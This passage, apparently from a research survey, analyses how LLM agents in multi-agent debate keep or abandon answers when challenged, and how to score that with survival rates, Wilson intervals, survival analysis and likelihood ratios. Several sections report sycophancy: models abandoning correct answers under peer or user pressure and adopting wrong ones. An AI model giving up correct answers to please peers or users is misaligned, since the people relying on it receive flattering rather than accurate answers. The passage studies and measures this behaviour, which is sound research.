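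Some of the gap between debate and reflection is built into the comparison. In debate, the receiver reads a specific new answer from a peer, whereas in reflection it sees only its own answer and usually has to work out a different one afresh. The researchers also filled the space before the forced answer with other text. Neutral filler left the gap on Qwen intact, at 47 points, so the number of tokens alone doesn't explain it. Reasoning copied from another question cut the gap from 43.0 to 4.6 points, mainly by raising the reflection rate to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell only to 52.6%. This result is hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that unrelated reasoning undoes a peer's influence.

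The content of a peer's argument still has an effect. In the same models, a peer's reasoning moved the receiver more than the peer's bare answer did. A model processes every line of the peer's derivation before it writes anything, and it may weigh the argument then. It can probably detect that 71 is the wrong product, because the mistake is on the page. It has much less room for a long check that the peer's text doesn't already contain. Also, a third of the debate changes on Qwen, and about half on the other two models, were still unsettled when the receiver began to write.

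The timing results weaken the idea that an agent reads an objection, works through it and then decides. This applies to kept answers too, because the forced choice already matched them 97–99% of the time in both debate and reflection. So a kept answer often doesn't show that the agent checked it in writing and the answer passed. However, all three models are small, and larger models that reason at length before answering may settle on an answer later.

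### Commitment to a stated answer

Re-asking doesn't remove the effect of commitment, because the receiver's earlier answer is normally in its context in both runs. To measure that effect, researchers have to hide the answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

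The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | close to 0% | 0% |
| Opposes the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The figure of about 12% follows from the averages that Kumaran and colleagues report. Compared with blank advice, opposing advice raised the rate at which the model changed its answer by roughly 73 points when its first answer was hidden and 39 when it was visible. Showing the model its first answer therefore roughly halved the effect of the same opposing advice. It also made the model overconfident. With blank advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the first answer was hidden, but about 21 points too high when it was visible.

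Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model kept a visible answer because it was copying it without rereading the question, or because it favoured any answer already in the prompt. To test for copying, they gave the model the easy task of deciding which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not just copying. To test whether it favoured any visible answer, they attributed the answer to another model. The rate of change was then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, so the bias appeared only when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own.

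Other work also suggests that models favor answers they have already given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. On GPQA, GPT-4o's separate attempts at the same question disagreed 22.4% of the time, but the model changed only 8.8% of its answers when the prompt showed the previous one and asked it to answer again.

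Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, such advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, given the adviser's stated accuracy, while agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount. When the answer was visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after correcting for the confidence boost from seeing it. A receiver can therefore be too attached to its own answer and too sensitive to contradiction at once. Its keep rate depends on the relative strength of these two biases, which have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

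The control must therefore show the receiver as much of its own earlier response as the challenge does. If only the challenge shows the earlier answer, the comparison mixes the effect of commitment to that answer with the effect of the peer. A researcher who wants to reduce commitment could hide the first answer in both runs or present it as another agent's, but either choice makes the test less like ordinary debate, where agents see their own previous responses.

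Qian ran opinion debates in committees of two or three agents and found signs of commitment in current models on questions with no correct answer. For the two open-weight models in the study, Qian measured the probability of each answer option before successive turns. Before Qwen3.8-27B had stated an answer, the option it went on to choose had a probability of 45.9%. By its next turn, with that answer in its context, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to merely having stated an answer. However, the context had also grown by part of the discussion, so this comparison isolates commitment less cleanly than hiding the answer does.

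After that first jump, opposition made little difference. When a peer pushed back, the probability of the option already chosen rose by 3.0 points on average for Qwen3.8-27B and fell by 1.3 for Inkling. Over whole debates, 92.2–96.6% of choices stayed the same, but this is weaker evidence because it includes debates in which the peers mostly agreed with each other.

To test the effect of real opposition, Qian secretly told one agent in each pair to argue against the message it was answering. Among the agents that faced this opposition, 7.7% changed their option, compared with 6.4% when the same debates continued naturally. By this comparison, the added opposition accounted for only 1.3 percentage points of change. The challenged agents did respond to the arguments. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, usually went from agreeing completely with its earlier statement to mostly agreeing with it. Agents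 seldom switched options, but in the unforced debates, those that told a critic they strongly agreed with the criticism did so in 55–100% of cases, depending on the committee.

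## Computing the survival rate over repeated debates

The survival rate (SVR) condenses a series of challenges into one number. Over $D$ debates in which an agent is the receiver, let $r$ be the number of times it kept its answer and $c$ the number of times it changed it. Jiang and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{SVR} = \frac{r-c}{D}.$$

Suppose agent A defends 246 in five debates, keeps it in four and gives it up in one. Its SVR is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and its keep rate is 4/5 = 0.8. If every debate counts as either kept or changed, then $c = D - r$, and

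$$\mathrm{SVR} = \frac{r-(D-r)}{D} = 2\cdot\frac{r}{D} - 1.$$

SVR is therefore twice the keep rate minus one. It is 1 if the agent always kept its answer, 0 if it kept it half the time and −1 if it always changed it. The two measures rank agents identically, so SVR adds no information to the keep rate. SVR measures how often an agent keeps an answer, so a value of zero doesn't mean that the answer is as likely to be right as wrong. An agent that keeps 90% of its wrong answers will have an average SVR of 0.8 on them.

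### What dividing by the number of debates corrects

Dividing by $D$ makes agents with different numbers of debates comparable. An agent that kept its answer in 4 of 4 debates and one that kept it in 12 of 20 both have $r - c = 4$, but their survival rates are 1 and 0.2. Debate counts normally differ in the procedure of Jiang and colleagues because it always challenges the agent with the highest current score. Some agents are never the receiver, so their SVR is undefined and a pre-debate signal serves as their score. After an agent's first debate, SVR completely replaces that signal and the score becomes either 1 or −1. Jiang and colleagues call the method Bayesian-inspired, but a full Bayesian update would gradually reduce the influence of the earlier estimate as debates accumulated.

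The survival rate doesn't adjust for the strength of the challengers. A kept answer counts the same whether the opposing argument was subtle or contained an obvious slip. Jiang and colleagues prefer challengers that look reliable, which probably makes the tests harder but doesn't make them equally hard.

The survival rate also doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the question. Nikeghbal and colleagues measured average flip rates that correspond to survival rates for correct answers of 0.58 in elementary mathematics and −0.62 in moral disputes. A score of 0.2 would therefore be low for elementary mathematics but high for moral disputes.

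The formula also treats every debate as a separate trial, so $D$ overstates the amount of evidence when debates are not independent. Two challengers that make the same mistake test the answer in nearly the same way, so the second outcome adds less evidence than the first. Rerunning a debate with the same challenger at temperature 0 will mostly reproduce the earlier result. *Who Convinced Whom?* also warns against treating consensus among challengers that have already debated each other as independent corroboration.

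### Small numbers of debates

An agent that keeps its answer in two of two debates has an SVR of 1, and an agent that keeps it in nine of ten has an SVR of 0.8. The first agent ranks higher even though it has been tested in only a fifth as many debates. A simple correction is to add one imaginary kept answer and one imaginary change to each record. The keep rates become 3/4 = 0.75 and 10/12 = 0.83, so the second agent ranks higher.

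This correction follows from Bayes' rule. If every keep rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after $r$ kept answers and $c$ changes the keep rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + r$ and $1 + c$, whose mean is $(r+1)/(D+2)$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this distribution for small evaluations with yes-or-no outcomes. They also recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed keep rate $k$ is

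$$\frac{k + \frac{z^2}{2D} \pm \frac{z}{2D}\sqrt{4Dk(1-k)+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{D}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The table applies both methods to four records.

| Answers kept | SVR | Corrected keep rate | 95% interval for the keep rate | The same interval as SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 34–100% | −0.32 to 1.00 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 44–100% | −0.12 to 1.00 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 57–100% | 0.13 to 1.00 |
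| 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 60–98% | 0.19 to 0.96 |

Two debates are too few to rule out that an agent changes its answer more often than it keeps it. Yet Jiang and colleagues accept an answer after it has survived only two or three challengers, depending on the model. But the evidence for the reversed order is also weak. Under the same Bayesian assumptions, there is only a 60% chance that the agent that kept its answer in nine of ten debates has the higher keep rate.

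The normal interval, $k \pm 1.96\sqrt{k(1-k)/D}$, fails badly here. When an answer survives two of two debates, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed outcomes, gives the same interval because every resample contains only kept answers. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

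Few survival rates for a single answer would pass that limit. With six agents, as in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a receiver has at most five different challengers. If the answer never changes in $D$ debates, the lower end of the Wilson interval is $D/(D+3.84)$, which takes 16 debates to exceed 80% and 35 to exceed 90%. Running that many debates requires adding agents or having the same agents write new arguments, and new arguments from the same agents are not fully independent.

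Samples can also be small in studies that start with many questions, because only some questions produce a usable challenge. On one of its two benchmarks, *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) had 8 to 15 cases per model in which the receiver was right and the other agent wrong. Even if a receiver kept its answer in all eight cases, the interval for its survival rate would reach down to 68%.

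### Choices the formula leaves open

Two researchers can apply the formula to the same transcripts and get different scores, because it doesn't cover every outcome. For example, an agent might keep its answer in seven debates, change it in one, and give an unreadable answer in two. Leaving out the unreadable answers gives (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. Including them in $D$ but in neither $r$ nor $c$ gives (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6, and the relation to the keep rate no longer holds. Counting them as changes gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Leaving them out is the clearest option for a measure of stability, and *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes any response from which its software can't extract an answer. A penalty may still be useful for a system that has to return an answer.

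The formula counts a switch to a third answer, one that neither side proposed, as a change. This is reasonable for measuring whether the original answer survived, but such a switch doesn't support the challenger's answer. The distinction affects few cases when the receiver starts out right. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, 49 of 51 receivers that abandoned a correct answer adopted the wrong answer they had read. Third answers may be more common when the receiver starts out wrong, since it still has to find the correct answer.

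Reversals make a larger difference. Suppose agent A begins with 246, switches to 256 after one challenge and returns to 246 after the next. There are three ways to score this:

- If the program compares each answer with the one just before it, A changed twice and its SVR is −1.
- If the program compares each answer with A's first answer, A changed once and kept once, and its SVR is 0.
- If the program compares only the first and last answers, A kept its answer and its SVR is 1.

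Jiang and colleagues define a kept answer relative to the agent's initial belief, which suggests the second method. Starting each debate afresh from the original answer avoids the problem. If the debates have to form one long conversation, researchers can count the two events separately. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) has separate measures for the turn at which a model first changes its position and the number of changes.

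Pooling debates across questions gives more weight to questions with more debates. If an agent keeps its answer in neither of two debates on one question and in all 18 on another, the pooled SVR is 0.9, which describes a typical debate. The average of the two questions' scores is 0.5, which describes a typical question. The average is usually the better choice when the program decides how many debates each question gets.

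Pooling also makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose an agent debates four challengers on each of ten questions, keeping its answer in all four debates on eight questions and changing it in all four on the other two. Treating the 40 debates as independent gives a keep rate of 80% with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. A formula that accounts for the grouping by question gives a standard error of 12.6 points, the same as for one debate on each of ten questions. Bowyer and colleagues report that even this adjustment is unreliable for small samples. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

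Free-text answers add another source of error, because a language model often decides whether two answers match. An interval based on its judgments doesn't account for its mistakes. Arawjo found that such an interval can be unreliable even when the model and human graders agree closely, and recommends having people label a random subset and using those labels to correct the estimate.

### A score for an answer and a score for an agent

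Jiang and colleagues compute SVR for one agent's answer to one question and don't carry the score over to other questions. Adding up the same counts over hundreds of questions gives a long-run score for the agent. If agent A keeps its answer in 180 of 200 debates on many topics, the interval for its keep rate is narrow, at 85–93%. But this rate measures how often A keeps its answer when challenged, whatever the answer is, so it doesn't make A's answer of 246 any more likely to be right.

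Long-run survival rates resemble the scores in older reputation systems. Zhang and colleagues describe Beta Reputation, which updates a Beta distribution from positive and negative feedback, and TrueSkill, which rates online game players from past match results. They argue that past performance may not predict how an agent behaves on a new task, and their own system combines an agent's history with evidence from the current question. Feedback in reputation systems normally concerns the quality of past work. A survival rate is weaker evidence because it records only how often the agent kept its answer.

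Agents differ greatly in how often they change their answers when challenged. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had a panel of models judge the same set of candidate answers, then showed each model its peers' verdicts. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%, which correspond to survival rates of 0.99 and 0.48. Replacing the peers' verdicts with random ones barely changed the ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.99), so these long-run scores mostly reflect each model's general tendency to keep or change its answers. If a program pooled survival rates across different models to compare two answers, an answer would have a large advantage just because it came from GLM-5-Turbo.

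Some of this difference appears without any peer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested current models on questions about images and, as a control, asked the questions again without a peer. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.79% of its correct answers in the control, while the rates for Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 were indistinguishable from zero. The paper subtracts each model's control rate before reporting the effect of a peer, and a long-run score needs the same adjustment.

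A change of answer should also affect the two scores differently. If new evidence shows that 256 is wrong, agent B's switch should lower the score of 256 but count in B's favor. *FIGS* (2026) ran GPT-5.6-Luna through 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence and the right response was to revise the earlier position. A standard method of counting changes recorded a flip in 25 of them. It would be a mistake to count those flips against the model, as a long-run survival rate would.

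### Other measures of stability

Researchers use several other measures, which answer different questions.

| Measure | Question it answers | Does it need known answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | How often does the agent keep this answer when challenged? | No |
| Flip rate | How often does the agent give up correct answers? | Yes |
| Time until the first failure | How many challenges in a row does a correct answer withstand? | Yes |
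| Loss of certainty | Has the agent become less sure of what it is writing? | No, but it needs token probabilities |

The flip rate counts only answers that were initially correct, so it can be computed on benchmarks, where the correct answers are known, but not for a new question. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and abandons 12 of those after a challenge. It also changes 10 of its 40 wrong answers. Its flip rate is 12/60, or 20%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by all trials instead, which would give 12% for the lost correct answers and 22% for changes of any kind. Dividing the lost correct answers by all trials can make a less accurate agent look steadier. An agent that started with 30 correct answers and abandoned six would score 6%, although it also lost 20% of its correct answers.

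*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) splits the flip rate into four rates, by the direction of the change and whether the opinion the model read was right. It also reports how often models keep correct answers and how often they keep incorrect ones. These two figures are the most useful for interpreting a survival rate, because they show whether wrong answers are less stable than right ones.

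### Time until the first failure

A keep rate treats debates as interchangeable, but pressure can build up within one long conversation. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death or equipment failure. They tested nine models. When a model answered a question correctly, they sent it up to eight follow-up messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed with the answer. The event was the model's first incorrect answer. The messages came from a user and didn't include a worked argument, as a peer's would, but the method carries over directly to peer challenge.

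The central quantity is the hazard, $h(t)$, which is the probability of failing at turn $t$ for an answer that has lasted until then. The probability of still being correct after turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t)).$$

With a constant hazard of 10% per turn, $S(8) = 0.9^8 = 0.43$. An agent can therefore keep its answer in 90% of individual challenges, for an SVR of 0.8, and still lose it more often than not over eight turns. The hazard also shows when failures happen. An agent with a 40% risk at the first turn and a 4.6% risk at each later turn would have the same 43% survival rate, but most of its failures would come at the first turn.

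Some conversations end before the model fails. Researchers call these right-censored because they know only that the answer lasted at least until the conversation ended. Of the 140 test conversations that Li and colleagues used to test a warning system, 88 failed, at turn 5.7 on average, and 52 were still correct after turn eight. Averaging only the failures would make the models look too fragile. Counting the other 52 as lasting eight turns raises the average to about 6.6, which is still an underestimate.

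The Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for conversations that stop at different points, for instance because some run out of context. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used it to track how long models avoided unsafe replies. At each turn with a failure, the estimate multiplies the running survival probability by $1 - d/n$, where $d$ is the number of conversations that fail and $n$ is the number still running just before. For example, if two of ten conversations fail at the first turn, the estimate is 0.8. If three more then stop without failing, and one of the remaining five fails at the second turn, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Counting the three incomplete conversations as failures would give 0.4, and counting them as successes would give 0.7. The method assumes that the incomplete conversations would have failed at the same rate as those that continued, which is doubtful if agents that run out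 of context are also more likely to give in.

Unlike SVR, survival analysis can also adjust for other variables. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a logistic regression to all the steps at which an agent could still fail, with a term for each step and terms for the experimental conditions. A study of peer challenge could include terms for the challenger's model and the difficulty of the question.

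Li and colleagues conclude that the hazard isn't constant. In their data, it rose sharply when a follow-up message differed in meaning from the one before it, and the size of this effect changed over the conversation. They also argue that models with an accelerating risk fit the later turns better, but this evidence deserves some caution. One such model has a prediction error of 0.000 at turn eight, which is hard to reconcile with so many conversations surviving that turn. The follow-ups also ranged from mild doubt to insults, so unless their order varied between conversations, a change in risk could come from the type of message instead of its position.

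### Graded loss of certainty

SVR and time until failure register only a change of answer, so an agent that goes from certain to barely convinced still counts as having kept its answer. *SPINE* (2026) grades how firmly a model maintains its answer at each of up to 25 turns, from 0 for giving it up to 4 for full strength. The score is the sum of the grades divided by the maximum of 100. Two models that hold out for all 25 turns, one at strength 4 and the other at strength 2, would both have a collapse rate of zero but would score 1 and 0.5.

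Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, measure certainty from token probabilities instead. Their system runs debates about images, and in each round it computes an agent's average normalised log-likelihood (ANLL), which despite the name is a measure of uncertainty. It is the logarithm of the response's perplexity, so a lower value means more certainty. They expect an agent that gives in to a bad argument to become less certain, and call this certainty erosion. After the last round, the program does the following for each agent:

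1. It finds the earlier round in which the agent's ANLL was lowest.
2. It subtracts that value from the ANLL of the final round.
3. If the difference is more than half the standard deviation of the agent's ANLL over all rounds, it replaces the agent's final answer with the one from the more certain round.

Suppose agent A answers 246 in the first round with an ANLL of 0.20, is less confident in the second at 0.25, and answers 256 in the last at 0.40. The standard deviation is 0.085, so the threshold is about 0.04. The ANLL rises by 0.20 from the first round to the last, which exceeds the threshold, so the program restores 246.

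The threshold is less selective than it looks. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range of the data, so whenever the final round is the least certain, the rise in uncertainty is at least four times the threshold, however small it is in absolute terms. If an agent's certainty merely fluctuated at random over three rounds, the last would be the least certain a third of the time, triggering a rollback each time. Often the rollback would do no harm, because the earlier answer would be the same.

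Adding the rollback step raised average accuracy on three small open-weight models by 0.3, 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues tried five multipliers of the standard deviation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that gained 1.3 points. Accuracy was 50.2% at the default multiplier of 0.5, but between 42.2% and 47.2% at the other four, which is lower than the 48.9% without rollback. They tried these multipliers on the same benchmarks as their main results, so some of the gain may come from picking the best one.

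The premise that a persuaded agent becomes less certain may not hold in general either. Hu and Qu looked at the probability that small models gave each answer option. When a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, the probability of the wrong option rose from 0.06 to 0.85, nearly as high as the 0.90 the model had first given the correct one. Stated confidence can be just as uninformative. *Geometric Parrots* describes a case in which two models read the same peer responses and only one abandoned its correct answer, yet both reported 0.99 confidence before and after. DREAM averages over the whole response, so it may pick up hesitation in the reasoning that the final answer doesn't show, but it may equally pick up changes in wording unrelated to doubt.

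Jiang and colleagues compared counting with graded certainty by replacing SVR with the agent's certainty after each debate, averaged over its debates, and keeping the rest of their procedure the same. They measured certainty by lowest token log-likelihood, perplexity or stated confidence. With GPT-OSS-120B, SVR was 3.37 points more accurate than the best of these measures on olympiad maths and 1.13 points more accurate on a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions. The comparison didn't test the change in certainty from one round to another, which DREAM uses, so it doesn't show whether that change would do better than SVR.

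## How strongly a kept answer suggests a correct one

To turn a survival rate into a probability that an answer is correct, an observer has to know how often the same agent keeps its wrong answers. Suppose agent A keeps 90% of its correct answers under challenge. Sticking with 246 is then good evidence that 246 is correct if A keeps only 30% of its wrong answers, but no evidence if it keeps 90% of those too.

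### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The left side is the odds that a kept answer is correct. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds that the answer is correct before the challenge. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the keep rate for correct answers divided by the keep rate for wrong ones. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

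A kept answer is evidence of correctness only if the agent keeps correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being correct before the challenge (prior odds of 1). If the agent keeps 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a kept answer's probability of being correct rises from 50% to 75%. If it keeps 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

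Changing an answer is also evidence, usually against the original answer. If $k_c$ and $k_w$ are the keep rates for correct and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio for a change is $(1-k_c)/(1-k_w)$. The table applies both ratios to three hypothetical agents, starting from a 50% probability that the original answer is correct.

| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Ratio for a kept answer | Probability if kept | Probability if changed |
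|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 4.00 | 80% | 40% |

If an agent keeps most of its wrong answers, the fact that it kept an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. Since $k_c$ can't exceed 1, the ratio $k_c/k_w$ can't exceed $1/k_w$, which is 1.25 for an agent that keeps 80% of its wrong answers. The rare changes such an agent makes are much more informative. If an agent gives up most of its answers, including correct ones, the few it keeps may well be correct.

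The prior odds should come from disputed questions, because a challenge happens only when two agents disagree. Suppose two agents each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Agent A is right and agent B wrong on 16% of questions, and the reverse on another 16%. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, so starting from 80% would overstate the chance that a kept answer is correct.

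When a prior comes from a pre-debate signal, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio from the challenge can count the same evidence twice. If an agent keeps an answer mainly because its model gave that answer a high probability from the start, a prior based on token probabilities already includes most of the evidence from the challenge. In that case, the likelihood ratio should be estimated from answers with similar initial probabilities.

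### When repeated survivals multiply

If an answer survives $n$ independent challenges, the likelihood ratio for the whole series is $(k_c/k_w)^n$. A ratio of 1.5 per challenge becomes 3.4 after three, which raises a 50% probability that the answer is correct to 77%. Independent here means that surviving one challenge doesn't change the chance of surviving the next, among correct answers and wrong answers considered separately.

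Without independence, each new factor has to describe only the answers that have survived so far. For two challenges the ratio is

$$\frac{k_c}{k_w}\times\frac{P(\text{kept again}\mid\text{kept once, correct})}{P(\text{kept again}\mid\text{kept once, wrong})}.$$

When a rerun merely reproduces the earlier debate, the second factor is 1.

The second factor can fall below 1. Suppose an agent keeps 80% of its correct answers. Also suppose that half of its wrong answers are slips, which it keeps 10% of the time, and the other half are misconceptions, which it keeps 90% of the time.

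| Challenges survived | Correct answers remaining | Wrong answers remaining | True ratio | Probability, from 50% | Probability if we assumed independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 1.60 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 1.56 | 61% | 72% |
| 3 | 51% | 36.5% | 1.40 | 58% | 80% |

The first challenge removes most of the slips. Nearly all the remaining wrong answers are misconceptions, which the agent is less likely to abandon than its correct answers. Each further challenge an answer survives is therefore slight evidence that it is wrong.

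Keep rates can also change during a debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents running Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard abandoned 55.5% of their correct answers in the second round and 70.0% in the third. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that agents that had kept correct answers in the first round of debate resisted less in the second. Raising one round's keep rate to a power is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how often answers survive several rounds. Starting every challenge from the original answer removes this problem, but the wrong answers are still a mixture of slips and misconceptions.

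### Ratios from debates among small models

*The Cost of Consensus* includes the rates needed to put a lower limit on the likelihood ratio. They come from the third and last round of debate.

| Questions | Model | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 1.15 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 0.34 |
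| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 1.07 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 1.04 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 0.93 |

On GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents kept 93.1% of their correct answers and at most 81.2% of their wrong ones, so a correct answer was at least 1.15 times as likely to be kept as a wrong one (0.931/0.812). At a ratio of 1.15, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct rises to about 53% after surviving one challenge and about 60% after surviving three independent challenges, and it would have to survive 16 to reach 90%.

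These figures are lower limits because they leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers that agents abandon, $r$ the share of wrong answers that they correct, and $s$ the share of wrong answers that they replace with other wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{1-a}{1-r-s},$$

and the table assumes that $s$ is zero.

The missing share, wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, may be large. In the same paper, mixed teams of Qwen and Llama agents changed 34.9% of their answers in the last round on GSM-Hard. At most 1.6% of all answers went from correct to wrong and 6.4% from wrong to correct, which leaves about 27% that went from one wrong answer to another. If the Qwen agents in the table replaced wrong answers with other wrong ones as often as they corrected them, their ratio would be 1.49. Keeping an answer through one challenge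 would then raise the probability that it is correct from 50% to 60%, and keeping it through three independent challenges would raise it to 77%.

For Ministral on GSM-Hard, the limit of 0.34 does not settle whether a kept answer is evidence for or against correctness. The ratio would be exactly 1 if the agents replaced 59% of their wrong answers with other wrong ones. This is quite possible, because they abandoned 70% of their correct answers, apparently in large part because of the longer context. For Llama, the ratio would reach 1 if the agents replaced only about 3% of their wrong answers with other wrong ones on GSM-Hard, or about 6% on MMLU-Hard, so its true ratios are probably above 1.

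For the Qwen agents on GSM-Hard, changed answers were more informative than kept ones. The agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers and at least 18.8% of their wrong ones. If an answer starts with a 50% chance of being correct, a change therefore lowers that chance to 27% or less, while keeping the answer raises it to at least 53%. The evidence is stronger if agents A and B both behave like these agents and exactly one of them is right, with even odds. If A keeps 246 and B gives up 256, and the two outcomes are independent, the probability that 246 is correct rises to about 76% or more.

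However, these rates reflect agreement as well as challenge, since each agent read responses from nine peers and some of them agreed with it. When most agents get a question right, a correct agent reads mostly agreement and a wrong one mostly opposition, so agents that followed the majority without checking any reasoning would keep more correct answers than wrong ones. Some answers would also have changed without peers. Under self-correction, the Qwen agents abandoned 6.2% of their correct answers on GSM-Hard, nearly as many as in debate.

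In the same study, agents using a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, abandoned none of their correct answers in the last round on GSM-Hard, and no team changed its answer. Because teams kept all their answers, both correct and wrong, surviving the round did not change the probability that a team answer was correct, which stayed at only 58.6%.

A small test of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, allows a more direct estimate. In the first round of revision on GSM-Hard, its agents changed 6.1% of their answers, and at most 0.5% of all answers went from correct to wrong. If 70% of the first answers were correct, as the model's accuracy on its own suggests, the agents kept about 99% of their correct answers and 81% of their wrong ones, so they were about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one. On MMLU-Hard, the same calculation gives 99% and 69%, for a ratio of 1.4.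 Fewer than one in eight of the abandoned answers had been correct. These estimates are rough because the test used only 100 questions from each benchmark, but again, changing an answer was much stronger evidence that it was wrong than keeping it was that it was correct.

### Other evidence on whether correct answers hold better

Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B agents in groups of three and gave them questions on common sense, exam subjects and school maths. More answers changed from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. This doesn't show that correct answers were less likely to be kept, because it compares counts instead of rates, and an accurate agent starts with many more correct answers than wrong ones.

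A kept answer can be evidence of correctness even when debate lowers accuracy. In the MMLU debates in *HCP-MAD*, debate turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, but the agents kept 82% of their correct answers and at most 67% of their wrong ones, a ratio of at least 1.23.

The weakest model's results in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* are harder to explain this way. The accuracy of groups of three Mistral agents on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 24.4%. Since about two-thirds of their answers were wrong at the start, they probably gave up correct answers at a much higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. Prompting agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce the harmful changes.

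Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found large differences between models in how often agents corrected a wrong majority answer. The agents, usually in teams of three, debated logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. They discussed one character at a time. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the correct role in over 97% of cases. Those that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents were therefore at least 1.48, 1.39 and 1.01 times as likely, respectively, to keep a correct majority answer as a wrong one. But an agent in the majority faces little opposition, so these ratios are weak evidence of how it would respond to a strong challenge.

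Wu and colleagues also found that agents in a minority kept correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This doesn't show that they kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is what would make a kept answer evidence of correctness. If agents kept 60% of their correct minority answers and corrected 30% of their wrong ones, they might still have kept the other 70% of the wrong ones, and the ratio of the two keeping rates would be 0.86. An agent that prefers its own first answer, whether or not it is correct, would produce the same pattern, and Wu and colleagues attribute their result to such a preference.

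The analysis of the arguments is more encouraging, though not conclusive. DeepSeek-R1 graded the soundness of the agents' reasoning. Agents that followed well-graded arguments ended up correct in over 90% of cases, while agents that didn't were correct in under 55%, with one exception. But the grader had the solution to each puzzle, so the well-graded arguments presumably tended to favour correct answers.

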